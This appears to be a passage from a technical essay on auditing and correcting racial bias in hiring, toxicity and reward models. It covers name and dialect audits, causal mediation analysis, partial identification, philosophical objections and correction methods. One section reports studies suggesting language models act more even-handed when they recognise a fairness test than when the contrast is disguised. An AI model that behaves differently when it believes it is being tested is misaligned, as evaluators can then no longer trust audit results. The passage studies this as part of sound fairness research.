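Tweets and chatbot answers usually have no applicant's name to change, so audits of toxicity classifiers and reward models change the dialect instead. In their 2019 study, Sap and colleagues gave a few examples of sentence pairs scored by PerspectiveAPI, a toxicity detector from Google's parent company. "I saw him yesterday" got a toxicity score of 6%, while "I saw his ass yesterday" got 95%, even though speakers of African American English understand it as equally harmless.

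Their experiment with annotators, described earlier, instead kept each tweet fixed and changed what the annotators knew about its author. Annotators were more lenient towards African American English when they were told a tweet's likely dialect or prompted to consider its author's race, but only the prompt about race significantly reduced how offensive they personally found the tweets.

An audit that changes only the stated race could miss a penalty for dialect, or even find a gap in the opposite direction. The choice of annotators also matters, because *Annotators with Attitudes* reports that PerspectiveAPI's scores agree more closely with the ratings of people with certain attitudes and identities than with those of other people.

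In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language. They took 1,843 prompts from a public benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into the dialect with software that applies fixed rules of grammar and spelling. For example, the software changed "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" to "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

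They first translated the prompts and both answers, and counted how often each model gave the better answer the higher score. Accuracy fell in all 17 models, by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant in 12. Unlike the audit gap, accuracy would not change if a reward model deducted the same number of points from every answer in the dialect, because it depends only on which of the two answers scores higher. The drop therefore shows that the models became worse at telling good answers from bad ones. On the question about the PIN, for example, one model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the answer revealing the number higher in the translation. The measure assumes that the better answer is still better after translation.

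The researchers then compared each mainstream answer with its own translation into African American Language, which does give an audit gap. All 17 models scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. But the result did not hold for 2,365 human-written pairs, most of them a tweet in the dialect and its mainstream version. On these pairs, six models scored mainstream English significantly higher, nine scored African American Language significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference.

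Rewriting artefacts could explain part of the contrast. The rewritten version is the dialect one in the machine-translated pairs, but usually the mainstream one in the human-written pairs. Students who spoke the dialect rated the software's spelling changes only 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. If reward models give lower scores to awkward text, the machine-translated pairs would exaggerate the bias against the dialect, while the human-written pairs might hide some of it.

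The two sets differ in other ways. Tweets are unlike chatbot answers, and the human-written pairs had no prompt, so the models scored them after an empty one. The study therefore can't show how much of the large gap is due to dialect. A useful control would be to make mainstream text equally awkward without adding any racial cue, and to subtract any resulting drop in score from the gap.

All 17 models also scored answers in mainstream English higher when the prompt had been translated into African American Language. A chatbot trained on such scores would learn to answer speakers of the dialect in mainstream English. The case for a zero gap is less clear here than in hiring. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

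### Résumé audits in 2026

The recent résumé audits mostly test general-purpose language models that researchers prompt to act as recruiters. These models did not learn from one employer's ratings, so developers cannot use the results to predict what they will find in their own judgment models.

Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on 6,006 real job postings. Some of their results are below. A positive audit gap favours white names.

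| Model | Release | Only white version advanced | Only Black version advanced | Audit gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | February 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.1 (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.6 |

Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5 favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of these results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no significant gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training first shifted models from favouring white names to favouring Black ones, and then towards neutrality. The study did not test this explanation, and the only evidence that models favoured white names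 before this training comes from GPT-3.5, which advanced 91% of all applicants.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested five mostly newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They sent 40,726 requests about job applications, loans and emergency patients, and compared racial groups and genders on ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. Black names received hiring ratings 0.047 points higher than white names, a difference that would have been barely significant as a single test. Qwen3.5 slightly favored Black names in both audits, but only Gao and colleagues had enough pairs to rule out chance. Stronger models have been released since, and a developer who uses one has to repeat the test.

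Keita and colleagues audited older models and found that the differences depended heavily on the model. Of 30 comparisons between racial groups, 19 were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini and none for Llama. On average across models, the Asian versions received the highest salary estimates and the white and Native American versions the lowest. Models also had the most trouble identifying white and Native American applicants, so the ranking may partly reflect how clearly a résumé signalled that the applicant belonged to a minority.

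These gaps are mostly small, but Keita and colleagues cite an experiment with realistic hiring prompts that found differences of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test of discrimination, such as two résumés that are identical except for the name. In *FairFund-Bench* (2026), Martin Lukk had 14 language models divide $10,000 among people asking for charitable aid. When the requests made the racial contrast obvious, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When the requests also described different situations, which disguised the contrast, it did so only 2% of the time. The gaps between groups were also three to four times larger, though still small compared with the differences between situations.

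Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank identical applications from candidates who differed in race or, as a control, only in a detail such as a hobby. The models ranked the applications equally every time. When asked to explain the request in their own words, they described both kinds as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. The equal rankings may therefore be a reaction to the test or just a sensible response to identical applications, which makes it less certain that models hide a racial preference when they recognise the test.

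Measuring whether models recognize a fairness test is also difficult. When Vohra and Ravikiran offered "a test of fairness" as one of several answers, models chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74% of comparisons with no racial contrast. Without the suggested answer, they described only 2% of the disguised comparisons as fairness tests.

Forcing a model to choose between identical applications is a poor way to test for racial bias. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) had language models compare pairs of résumés. When the models had to choose, one group's selection rate was 0.39 times another's, far below the four-fifths threshold. When they could declare a tie, most models did so in at least 94% of comparisons. A model that finds no difference but has to choose may pick based on the order of the candidates.

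A better approach is to score each application separately, or to compare candidates with different qualifications and rotate the names so that every race appears equally often at every level of qualification. Vohra and Ravikiran used the second method for their rankings. The estimate then averages over many comparisons, none of which looks like a test by itself.

### What a zero audit gap can hide

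A model that is not given applicants' names scores both copies of an application the same, so the audit gap is exactly zero. The blinded hiring model passes the audit for this reason, even though it subtracts 2.3 points from the score of every applicant in neighbourhood 1 because of the evaluators' racial bias.

Including applicants' names in the model's inputs does not solve the problem. Suppose that half of the Black applicants and none of the white ones have a distinctive name, and that the developer fits a model on certificate, neighbourhood and whether the name is distinctive. Adding a distinctive name then lowers the prediction by 2.4 points on average, even though the evaluators deducted 4, because the model already applies part of the deduction through the neighbourhood. Among people with ordinary names, living in neighbourhood 1 still lowers the prediction by 2.0 points for those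 with the certificate and 2.4 points for those without it.

The developer could treat the neighbourhood as a cue and change that as well. The audit gap for the blinded model is then 2.3, which is the hidden penalty. In the variant where evaluators also deduct a point for a long commute, the gap is 3.3, and the test cannot separate the hidden penalty from the commute deduction. Free text is harder to test because nobody can list every phrase that carries information about race. Chen and Xiao removed the explicit personal details from 620 résumés and kept the languages identical. Nine models could still identify the intended ethnic or cultural group 76% of the time on average, and every time when the remaining cues were strong. However, the models' scores differed very little between groups, so being able to identify a group did not mean that they used the information.

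In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) had nine language models score about 10,000 real applications with names, locations and contact details removed. A name-swapping test would have found no difference in scores, because the models never saw the names. Yet in eight of the nine models, the racial group with the lowest selection rate had less than four fifths of the rate of the group with the highest. These gaps do not prove bias, because the groups may have differed in qualifications. They are also weak evidence about Black and white applicants in particular. GPT-4o selected 65.9% of Black applicants and 68.5% of white applicants, while the largest gap was between Asian and Native American applicants. The researchers work for Eightfold, whose own hiring model did better in the comparison. Measuring how much of such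 a gap comes through qualifications and how much through proxies requires a method that separates the two paths, as a benchmark called PopResume attempts to do.

The average can also hide biases that cancel out. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that models favoured non-white candidates when a job advertisement used inclusive language, and penalised them when it stressed "cultural fit". A developer who tested equal numbers of both kinds of advertisement could find an average gap near zero even though the models were biased on each kind. Reporting the gap separately for each kind would reveal both biases.

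Cancellation can also happen between individual applicants. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied employers that use one model to summarise résumés and another to score the summaries. They generated nearly a million summaries with four models, giving each résumé eight names in turn to signal different combinations of race and gender. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing the applicant's fit for the job. Two models then scored the applicants from 1 to 10.

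When the scoring models read the original résumés, average scores differed significantly between groups. When they read only the final sentence of the summary, the group averages were practically equal, but individual scores became less stable. With GPT-4o-mini as the scorer, the eight versions of an application differed by 2 points or more in 14% of cases, compared with 5% for the original résumés. The researchers also measured how often a name would change a decision. If k of the eight versions reach the pass mark, the share of pairs with different outcomes is

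k(8 − k) / 28

At a pass mark of 6, this averaged 8.8% for the final sentences and 5.6% for the résumés. No group gained consistently, so the audit gap would be close to zero, but an applicant could still pass or fail because of a name.

Much of this instability is random variation between runs. Nghiem and colleagues ran every summary twice under the same name. In 72–88% of the cases where changing the name had an unusually large effect on the tone of the final sentence, rerunning the model with the same name did too. They suggest using repeat runs, which require no data on race, to find unstable cases and send them to a person.

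A nonzero gap also needs interpretation, because a name may signal social class as well as race. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between the callback rate for a name and the education of the mothers who chose it. They also assigned addresses at random. An address in a wealthier, better-educated or whiter neighbourhood raised callbacks, but it did not help applicants with Black names more than those with white names. If employers had mainly been inferring poverty from the names, one might expect it to have helped applicants with Black names more. This evidence concerns employers in 2001 and 2002, and a model may have learned different associations. A developer can repeat both checks on a model by pairing each name with different addresses, and by using several names for each race that differ in the typical education of the parents who choose them.

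## Splitting a racial gap by causal path

The blinded hiring model shows no audit gap when only names change, but its average scores for white and Black applicants differ by 3.5 points. Mediation analysis divides this difference among the causal paths through which race affects the score. The developer can use it to find how much of the difference runs through the certificate, how much through the neighbourhood and how much through neither.

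### Causal graphs and mediators

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. A directed path is a chain of arrows that all point forwards, and a mediator is a variable in the middle of such a path. In the hiring example, two paths lead from race to the evaluators' rating:

race → rating

race → certificate → rating

The blinded model has different paths:

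race → certificate → prediction

race → neighbourhood → prediction

The evaluators and the model therefore need separate graphs. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) also uses one graph for the process that produced the data and another for the prediction algorithm. Blinding a model to an input removes only that input's arrow to the prediction, and the other arrows may not match the original process. Here the certificate's weight rises from 10 to 10.5, and neighbourhood gains an arrow that is absent from the evaluators' graph.

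### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(r, M(s)) be the score an applicant would get if treated as a person of race r, with the mediators the applicant would have as a person of race s. E is the average over applicants.

total effect = E[Y(white, M(white))] − E[Y(Black, M(Black))]

natural direct effect = E[Y(white, M(Black))] − E[Y(Black, M(Black))]

natural indirect effect = E[Y(white, M(white))] − E[Y(white, M(Black))]

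The total effect is the change in the average score when race changes from Black to white and the mediators change with it. The direct effect is the change when evaluators treat everyone as white instead of Black, but everyone keeps the certificate status they would have as a Black applicant. The indirect effect is the further change when everyone also gets the certificate status they would have as a white applicant. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

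If the evaluators treated people as white but those people held certificates at the Black rate, their average rating would be 50 + 10 × 0.4 = 54. The Black average is 50 and the white average is 56, so the direct effect is 54 − 50 = 4 and the indirect effect is 56 − 54 = 2.

| | Evaluators' ratings | Blinded model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect | 4 | 0 |
| Through the certificate | 2 | 2.1 |
| Through the neighbourhood | 0 | 1.4 |
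| Total | 6 | 3.5 |

Blinding has turned part of the direct effect into indirect effects. Of the 4 points, 1.4 now run through the neighbourhood and 0.1 through the certificate's inflated weight.

When evaluators value the same qualification differently by race, the split depends on which group's qualification rate is used. Suppose evaluators make no flat deduction but give white applicants 10 points for the certificate and Black applicants only 4. The averages are then 56 and 51.6, a gap of 4.4. With certificates at the Black rate, the direct effect is 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, which leaves 2 for the indirect effect. With certificates at the white rate, the direct effect is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points, which leaves 0.8. Both splits are correct, so a developer has to say which one they are reporting.

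### PopResume

Auditors who swap names on a résumé break the link between race and everything else on it, so they cannot measure indirect effects. To do that, they would need résumés on which education, experience, names and addresses differ by race as they do in the population, but collections of real résumés rarely record race.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built such a collection from official statistics. It contains about 60,800 résumés for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. A national survey supplied the race, gender, age, state and education of real workers aged 18 to 44. The researchers estimated each person's years of experience from a second survey, then drew a first name to fit the person's age and gender and a surname to fit their race. Fixed rules turned each profile into a résumé, so that nothing else on it would vary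 with race.

Four language models scored the text résumés from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four vision-language models scored pictures of the résumés with and without a generated photograph of the applicant. All the models predate 2026, and none was trained on a particular employer's ratings.

The researchers classed education and experience as job-related qualifications, and name and state as proxies, while acknowledging that other classifications are possible. Because qualifications and proxies can affect each other, the size of each path can depend on which one the analyst changes first. They therefore averaged over both orders. Let E(q, p) be the average score of people treated as white, with the qualifications typical of race q and the proxies typical of race p:

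effect through qualifications = ½ [E(white, white) − E(non-white, white)] + ½ [E(white, non-white) − E(non-white, non-white)]

The effect through proxies has the same form, with the proxies changing instead. The two effects add up to the natural indirect effect.

**The estimator.** Nobody observes a person treated as white who has a non-white applicant's mediators, so the researchers had to calculate such averages from the people they did observe:

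E[Y(white, M(non-white))] = sum over all combinations of mediators of (average score of white applicants with that combination) × (share of non-white applicants with that combination)

They made this calculation within each age and gender group and then averaged the results. In the hiring example, white applicants average 60 with the certificate and 50 without it. Since 40% of Black applicants hold the certificate, the calculation gives 60 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6 = 54, as before.

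Real data contain too many combinations to tabulate. Yu and colleagues therefore trained one set of models to predict the score and another to predict race, and used the race predictions to compute the weights. They combined the two sets so that errors in one matter little if the other is accurate, a property known as double robustness. They fitted the models on four fifths of the data, applied them to the remaining fifth, and repeated this until each fifth had been held out once. They resampled the data 500 times to get 95% intervals.

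The researchers looked for five patterns in 120 cases, half about race and half about gender. In the examples below, a positive number favours white applicants over all others.

| Pattern | Race and gender | Race only | Example for race (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, although the résumé has no photo and does not state race or gender | 49 of 80 | 23 of 40 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants: +0.69 |
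| Direct and indirect effects cancel | 6 of 120 | 2 of 60 | Llama 3.1, nurses: −0.39 direct, +0.47 indirect |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | 5 of 60 | GPT-4o-mini, construction labourers: +0.29 |
| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 | 5 of 60 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, software developers: −0.75 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 | 26 of 60 | GPT-4o-mini, accountants: +1.22 and −1.12 |

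Some cases fit more than one pattern, and some fit none. The effects are mostly small. Among the 23 direct effects of race for résumés without photos, 13 favoured white applicants and 10 favoured non-white ones. Only Mistral, which favoured non-white applicants by up to 2.9 points, had any effects larger than 0.7 points.

The best reason to split a gap by causal path is that effects along different paths can cancel out. GPT-4o-mini gave white and non-white accountants almost the same average score, with a total effect of 0.12 points that could be due to chance. But white accountants gained 1.2 points through education and experience and lost 1.1 through name and state. An employer who checked only the averages would miss that the model was reacting to names or states. If the employer then removed names and states from the résumés, a gap in favour of white applicants could appear.

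The direct effects on résumés without photos are harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues suggest that the models inferred race from details such as names or education and used it in the score. But names and education are mediators in their analysis, so effects through them should count as indirect. Race has no other way to affect the score when a model is given only the résumé, so the direct effect should be zero, as it is for the blinded hiring model.

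More likely, the analysis recorded the mediators too coarsely. To make the estimates stable, the researchers sorted surnames into typically Asian, Black, white or neutral, states into four regions, and education into three levels. Any race-related difference within a category then counts as part of the "direct" effect. Similarly, in the hiring example, an auditor of the blinded model who had no record of neighbourhood would find a direct effect of 1.4 points, even though the model has never seen anyone's race.

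Photographs give a model another source of information about race. When the résumés included photos, the direct effect of race on GPT-4o's scores rose from near zero to 0.4–0.9 points in favour of non-white applicants in four of the five occupations. The photos may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, which the researchers did not control for. The researchers have not yet tested their method on models with planted biases, which would show how far to trust the estimates.

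### No unmeasured confounding

To interpret these numbers causally, the analyst has to assume that there is no unmeasured confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects any two of race, a mediator and the score. The mediators must also come after race in the causal order, and there must be overlap between the racial groups.

The earlier variation on the hiring example shows what can go wrong. In it, 60% of each group can do the job, but a third of the capable Black applicants lack the certificate. Suppose now that the evaluators ignore both race and the certificate. They judge ability in an unrecorded interview and give 60 points to everyone who can do the job and 50 to everyone else, so both groups average 56.

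A developer who has only race, certificates and ratings sees that certificate holders of both races average 60. Among people without a certificate, white applicants average 50 and Black applicants average 53.3, because a third of those Black applicants are capable. The formula gives 60 × 0.4 + 50 × 0.6 = 54 for people who are treated as white but hold certificates at the Black rate. Subtracting the Black average of 56 gives an estimated direct effect of −2, in favour of Black applicants, and the indirect effect is +2. The developer would report two biases that cancel out, although the evaluators had neither.

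Assigning perceived race at random would not solve this problem, because ability would still affect both the certificate and the rating. The assumption is easier to defend for a trained model than for its evaluators, because the developer has every input to the model and no unrecorded interview can affect its score. The link from race to the mediators still needs careful interpretation. The PopResume profiles, for example, come from people already working in each occupation, so an effect "through qualifications" reflects how nurses or accountants differ by race but does little to explain those differences.

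### Bounds when the assumption fails

If the developer cannot rule out confounding, the data are usually compatible with many values of the direct effect. Partial identification means reporting the range of those values instead of a single estimate.

The range can be very wide. Suppose ratings in the hiring example can only lie between 46 and 60, and the developer assumes nothing else. Black applicants averaged 50. If evaluators had treated them as white, their average could have been anything from 46 to 60, so the direct effect on them is between −4 and 10 points. This range includes the true value of 4, but also zero.

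Narrower ranges require assumptions about the causal graph. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) presents a method for data in which every variable has a limited number of values. An algorithm first finds the graphs that are compatible with the data, and the analyst discards those that contradict background knowledge, such as any in which a criminal record affects age. The method then represents each hidden factor by a variable with a limited number of states, which the paper proves can be done without losing generality. For example, if four yes-or-no variables share hidden causes, 17 states are enough. A sampling procedure repeatedly draws hidden factors and causal rules that fit the data, and computes the effect for each draw. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

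In a simulation with 50,000 observations, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. A spurious effect is the part of a gap that comes from common causes of race and the score rather than from race itself.

Rho and colleagues also applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The spurious effect of race came out as 23 to 28 points, and the direct and indirect effects as exactly zero. The direct and indirect effects had to be zero because the researchers chose a graph with no directed path from race to the score. A different graph would have given a different answer, and the researchers' own introductory example has an arrow from race to criminal record, because judges may be stricter with some defendants. The researchers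 argue that a spurious effect of this size should still count as unfair.

Their results for age show how little one may learn from bounds. The direct effect of being over 30 on the chance of a high score was between −24 and +0.1 percentage points. That interval is wider than the 20-point raw gap between the age groups. An interval this wide is a reason for developers not to use a single number as a correction.

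### The objection that race cannot vary alone

A direct effect of race is the effect of changing race while holding something else fixed. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that this is often incoherent, because much of what researchers hold fixed is part of what race is.

In a causal model, it must be possible to change one variable without thereby changing another. Race may not meet this requirement, a difficulty that Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) call the modularity problem in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. Nobody can change an object's colour from red to blue and keep its shade crimson, because crimson is a shade of red. Changing race while holding names, schools and neighbourhoods fixed runs into the same difficulty if they partly make up race as a social category. On this view, an arrow from race to neighbourhood is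 a mistake, because neighbourhood is not a separate thing that race affects.

The direct effect also depends on which mediators the analyst includes in the causal graph. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) compares a graph with a single arrow from race to wages with one that adds a mediator for a person's position in a racially segmented labour market. The people who draw these graphs may agree on every causal fact, but the second graph gives a smaller direct effect because part of the effect now runs through the mediator. An analyst who keeps adding mediators can make the direct effect disappear. If the direct effect is supposed to measure discrimination, the amount measured depends partly on the analyst's choice of mediators.

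Rose reaches a similar problem from economics. An evaluator sees a set of traits X, forms an impression of race r(X) from them, and chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, r(X), X)

Here U is how much the evaluator values an action. The traits, X, appear twice because they shape perceived race and may also affect U directly. In an experiment that Rose cites, people were more likely to see the same face as white when it appeared above a suit than above a janitor's overalls. Clothing might also affect a hiring decision directly. Because perceived race is a function of X, data on traits and decisions alone are not enough to separate the two effects.

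Rose offers two solutions. One is to find a trait that changes perceived race but is otherwise irrelevant to the decision. Correspondence experiments use names for this, and another study varied the skin colour of the hand holding an iPod in a classified advertisement. The other is to decide in advance which factors should affect the decision. A study of speeding tickets in Florida compared drivers caught at the same speed and found that minority drivers were less likely to get a reduced penalty. This counts as discrimination only if the penalty should depend on speed and not, for example, on the driver's attitude. Both solutions therefore depend on an assumption that cannot be derived from the data.

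### Perceived race as the cause

The usual reply, which underlies Gaebler and colleagues' prosecutor study, is that researchers need only change the race that the decision-maker perceives.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, respond that researchers must then say what a perception of race includes. On a thin view, it includes only something like skin colour or ancestry, while on a thick view it also brings associations and expectations that change how people interpret everything else. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann favour the thick view, partly because of psychological evidence. In one experiment, people were more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing was Black.

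On the thick view, giving two people identical records does not make them identical to the decision-maker. Suppose a prosecutor reads that a Black arrestee and a white arrestee both have no earlier arrests. If the prosecutor knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, the clean record is more surprising for the Black arrestee, so making the records equal has introduced a new difference between the two people.

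Gaebler and colleagues found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the recorded facts were similar, and concluded that perceived race had a limited effect. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that this conclusion needs the further fairness premise that people with the same recorded facts should be treated the same, even if those facts mean something different for each. They think researchers can test for discrimination but must state and defend such premises.

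The philosopher Naftali Weinberger suggests a different reply, that experiments change signals of race, such as names, and not race itself. Mossé and colleagues doubt that appealing to signals or to perceived race solves the problem. If race is bound up with names and schooling, they argue, so is the perception of race. And if names, schools and social position are all mere signals, little remains of race except appearance and ancestry, which amounts to rejecting the thick view without answering it.

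### Race as a summary of other traits

Mossé and colleagues propose keeping race and its components in separate causal models. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model describes the bird's behaviour by shade (crimson, scarlet, cyan) and another by colour (red, blue), and a mapping assigns each shade to a colour. Changing the colour then means changing the shade, so the shade need not be held fixed. Colour is a legitimate cause if replacing any shade of red with any shade of blue has the same effect on the bird's behaviour, a condition they call causal consistency.

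Race can be a cause in the same way, as a summary of traits such as appearance, ancestry, name and schooling. Changing race means changing some of those traits. The effect of race has a single value if all the relevant changes have the same effect, and approximately a single value if nearly all of them have effects close to the average.

The condition may fail, since changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé could affect employers differently from changing Harvard to Howard, a historically Black university. It does fail in the blinded hiring model if both names and neighbourhoods count as components of race, because changing the name has no effect and changing the neighbourhood has an effect of 2.3 points. A developer who reports one "effect of race" for that model has to say which change it refers to.

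The proposal answers the objection that such effects make no sense, but it does not settle which traits are part of race or which comparisons matter. Mossé and colleagues illustrate this with *Bostock v. Clayton County*, the 2020 Supreme Court case about an employer who fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost hers. The two sides could agree on what the employer would have done in each case, but they disagreed about whether changing the man's sex should leave his sexual orientation fixed.

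### What the objection changes in practice

Much of the dispute over what race is does not affect calculations on a trained model, because the model has a fixed list of inputs and the developer can change any of them and rerun it. The objection matters more when the developer decides what to call "direct" and how much of the evaluators' gap a correction should remove.

In the variant of the hiring example where evaluators also deduct a point for neighbourhood 1, the regression estimated the bias at 4 points with a control for neighbourhood and 4.6 without one. The objection is a reason to prefer 4.6 if living in neighbourhood 1 is part of what makes an applicant Black in the evaluators' eyes. Someone who thought the certificate was part of race too would count the whole 6.6-point gap. All three figures are consistent with the same ratings, so collecting more ratings will not show which one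 to use. The developer should report the components separately and state which ones the correction removes.

The objection weakens a finding of no bias more than a finding of bias. If evaluators rate the same application 4 points lower under a Black name, we can justify correcting the ratings with only the premise that identical applications deserve identical ratings. *Direct Effects* accepts worse treatment of identical résumés as evidence of discrimination and objects only to defining discrimination that way. But a direct effect of zero may just mean that the analyst counted the discrimination as an effect through a mediator.

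Even the premise about identical applications can fail. In the earlier variation, only Black applicants can be capable without the certificate, so an evaluator who rates them above other applicants without certificates may be judging ability correctly. If so, a developer who removed that difference as a direct effect of race would make the ratings less accurate. To check this, the employer needs evidence about how well people with and without certificates do the job.

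## Correcting models built on recorded features and text embeddings

A developer who has decided which effects of race count as bias can try to remove them from the model. The usual methods are averaging out race, stripping all information about race from the inputs, redacting racial cues from text, and restricting the model to chosen legitimate factors. These methods don't need a record of applicants' true quality, which developers of judgment models rarely have and which corrections based on later performance require. But each relies on an assumption about where the bias is, and the methods can give quite different scores on the same data.

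### Averaging out race

Averaging out race means fitting a model with race included, then averaging each person's predictions across racial groups, using the same group weights for everyone. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) proposed a method of this kind for contentious inputs such as zip codes and credit scores. The method removes the part of an input's weight that comes from acting as a proxy for race and keeps the rest, so it loses less accuracy than banning the input.

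Yang and Dobbie divide the method into two steps. The estimation step includes race in the regression so that the other inputs no longer stand in for it. The prediction step then gives everyone the average value for race. In the hiring example, this produces the score of 48 + 10 × certificate described earlier, and the gap falls from the blinded model's 3.5 points to 2.0.

Actuaries developed the same idea because the law bars insurers from pricing by certain traits, such as sex in the European Union. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, give a general formula for how a blinded model guesses the missing trait. Let μ(x, r) be the average rating of applicants with inputs x and race r. A blinded model then predicts

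μ(x, white) × P(white | x) + μ(x, Black) × P(Black | x)

The discrimination-free price, which Lindholm and colleagues introduced in earlier work, replaces the two probabilities with fixed weights:

μ(x, white) × P\*(white) + μ(x, Black) × P\*(Black)

Two applicants have certificates, but one comes from neighbourhood 0 and the other from neighbourhood 1. The evaluators would give either of them 60 if white and 56 if Black. The blinded model weights the Black rating at 14.3% in neighbourhood 0 and 72.7% in neighbourhood 1, so it predicts 59.4 for the first applicant and 57.1 for the second. With fixed weights of one half, both applicants get 58.

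*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) points out that if race has no effect on the ratings once the other inputs are known, μ(x, white) equals μ(x, Black), so the two formulas give the same answer.

### Choosing the weights

According to *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022), the discrimination-free price combines the regression with the weights P\*. The weights are usually each group's share of the population, but *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* also allows any other "socially justified" choice.

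In the hiring example, the weights do not affect the ranking, but they can change who passes if the employer uses a fixed pass mark. With a pass mark of 59, every certificate holder passes if all the weight is on white (50 + 10 × certificate), but nobody passes if the weights are equal (48 + 10 × certificate).

The choice matters more when evaluators value the same qualification differently by race. In an earlier variation, evaluators gave white applicants 10 points for the certificate and Black applicants 4. Equal weights make the certificate worth 7 points for everyone, so half of the undervaluation remains and now affects white applicants too. If the model had other inputs, a weight of 7 would also rank applicants differently than a weight of 10 would.

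Yang and Dobbie call their second method for such cases "minorities-as-whites". The developer trains the model only on white people, then uses it to score everyone. Yang and Dobbie argue for this method in the context of the courts, where biased policing may distort the criminal records and rearrests of nonwhite defendants more than those of white defendants. They illustrate both methods with a model that predicts who will miss a court date among 100 hypothetical defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. In this example, 80% of the Black defendants and 30% of the white defendants have a criminal record.

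| Model | Added risk for a criminal record (percentage points) | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race included | 54.1 | 20% | 80% |
| Race left out | 70.7 | 32% | 67% |
| Race averaged out | 54.1 | 37% | 64% |
| Trained on white defendants only | 66.6 | 20% | 53% |

Leaving race out of the model inflates the weight on a criminal record by 16.6 points, and averaging removes the inflation. Training on white defendants gives Black defendants the lowest predicted risk, but the gap of 33 points is nearly as large as when race is left out.

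If a judgment model is trained only on white applicants, the evaluators' treatment of Black applicants cannot affect its weights. But the model also never learns what an input indicates about Black applicants. In the earlier variation, a third of the capable Black applicants had no certificate. The model would treat them as unable to do the job, because no white applicant without a certificate can do it.

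When Yang and Dobbie applied both methods to New York City's pretrial system, substantially fewer Black defendants were detained than under commonly used algorithms. As of 2020, Yang and Dobbie knew of nobody using either method in practice.

The corrected score lies between the two races' predictions, whatever the weights. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) describes an alternative that lacks this property. In its example, men are the riskier group, and the premium for the riskiest customers rises above the price a model would set for men.

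### What averaging leaves behind

Averaging removes only the direct effect of race estimated in the regression. In the variant where the evaluators also deduct a point for neighbourhood 1, that deduction stays in the score whatever their motive, and the gap is 2.6 points.

Averaging out race can miss the bias entirely. In the earlier case where evaluators assume everyone in neighbourhood 1 is Black and deduct 4 points from each person there, the regression attributes the full deduction to neighbourhood. Averaging out race then changes no one's score, and the gap stays at 4.4 points.

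A developer who decides that neighbourhood is impermissible can treat it like race, by keeping it in the regression and then giving everyone the same value. This removes the deduction in both cases and reduces the gap to 2.0. Dropping neighbourhood before the regression is riskier because, if neighbourhood and certificate were correlated among applicants of the same race, the certificate's coefficient would absorb part of the neighbourhood deduction.

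### Removing all information about race

A more drastic correction changes the inputs until they carry no information about race. The linear version, called orthogonalisation, makes every input uncorrelated with race. *An algorithm for removing sensitive information* (Johndrow and Lum, 2017) aims to make the inputs together statistically independent of race, which is a stronger condition.

Johndrow and Lum adjust each input so that a person's rank in the whole population matches their original rank within their own racial group. Someone whose number of previous arrests is at the 70th percentile for their race gets the number at the 70th percentile overall. Inputs adjusted separately can still reveal race in combination, so the method adjusts them in sequence, ranking each person among people of the same race with similar values on the inputs already adjusted.

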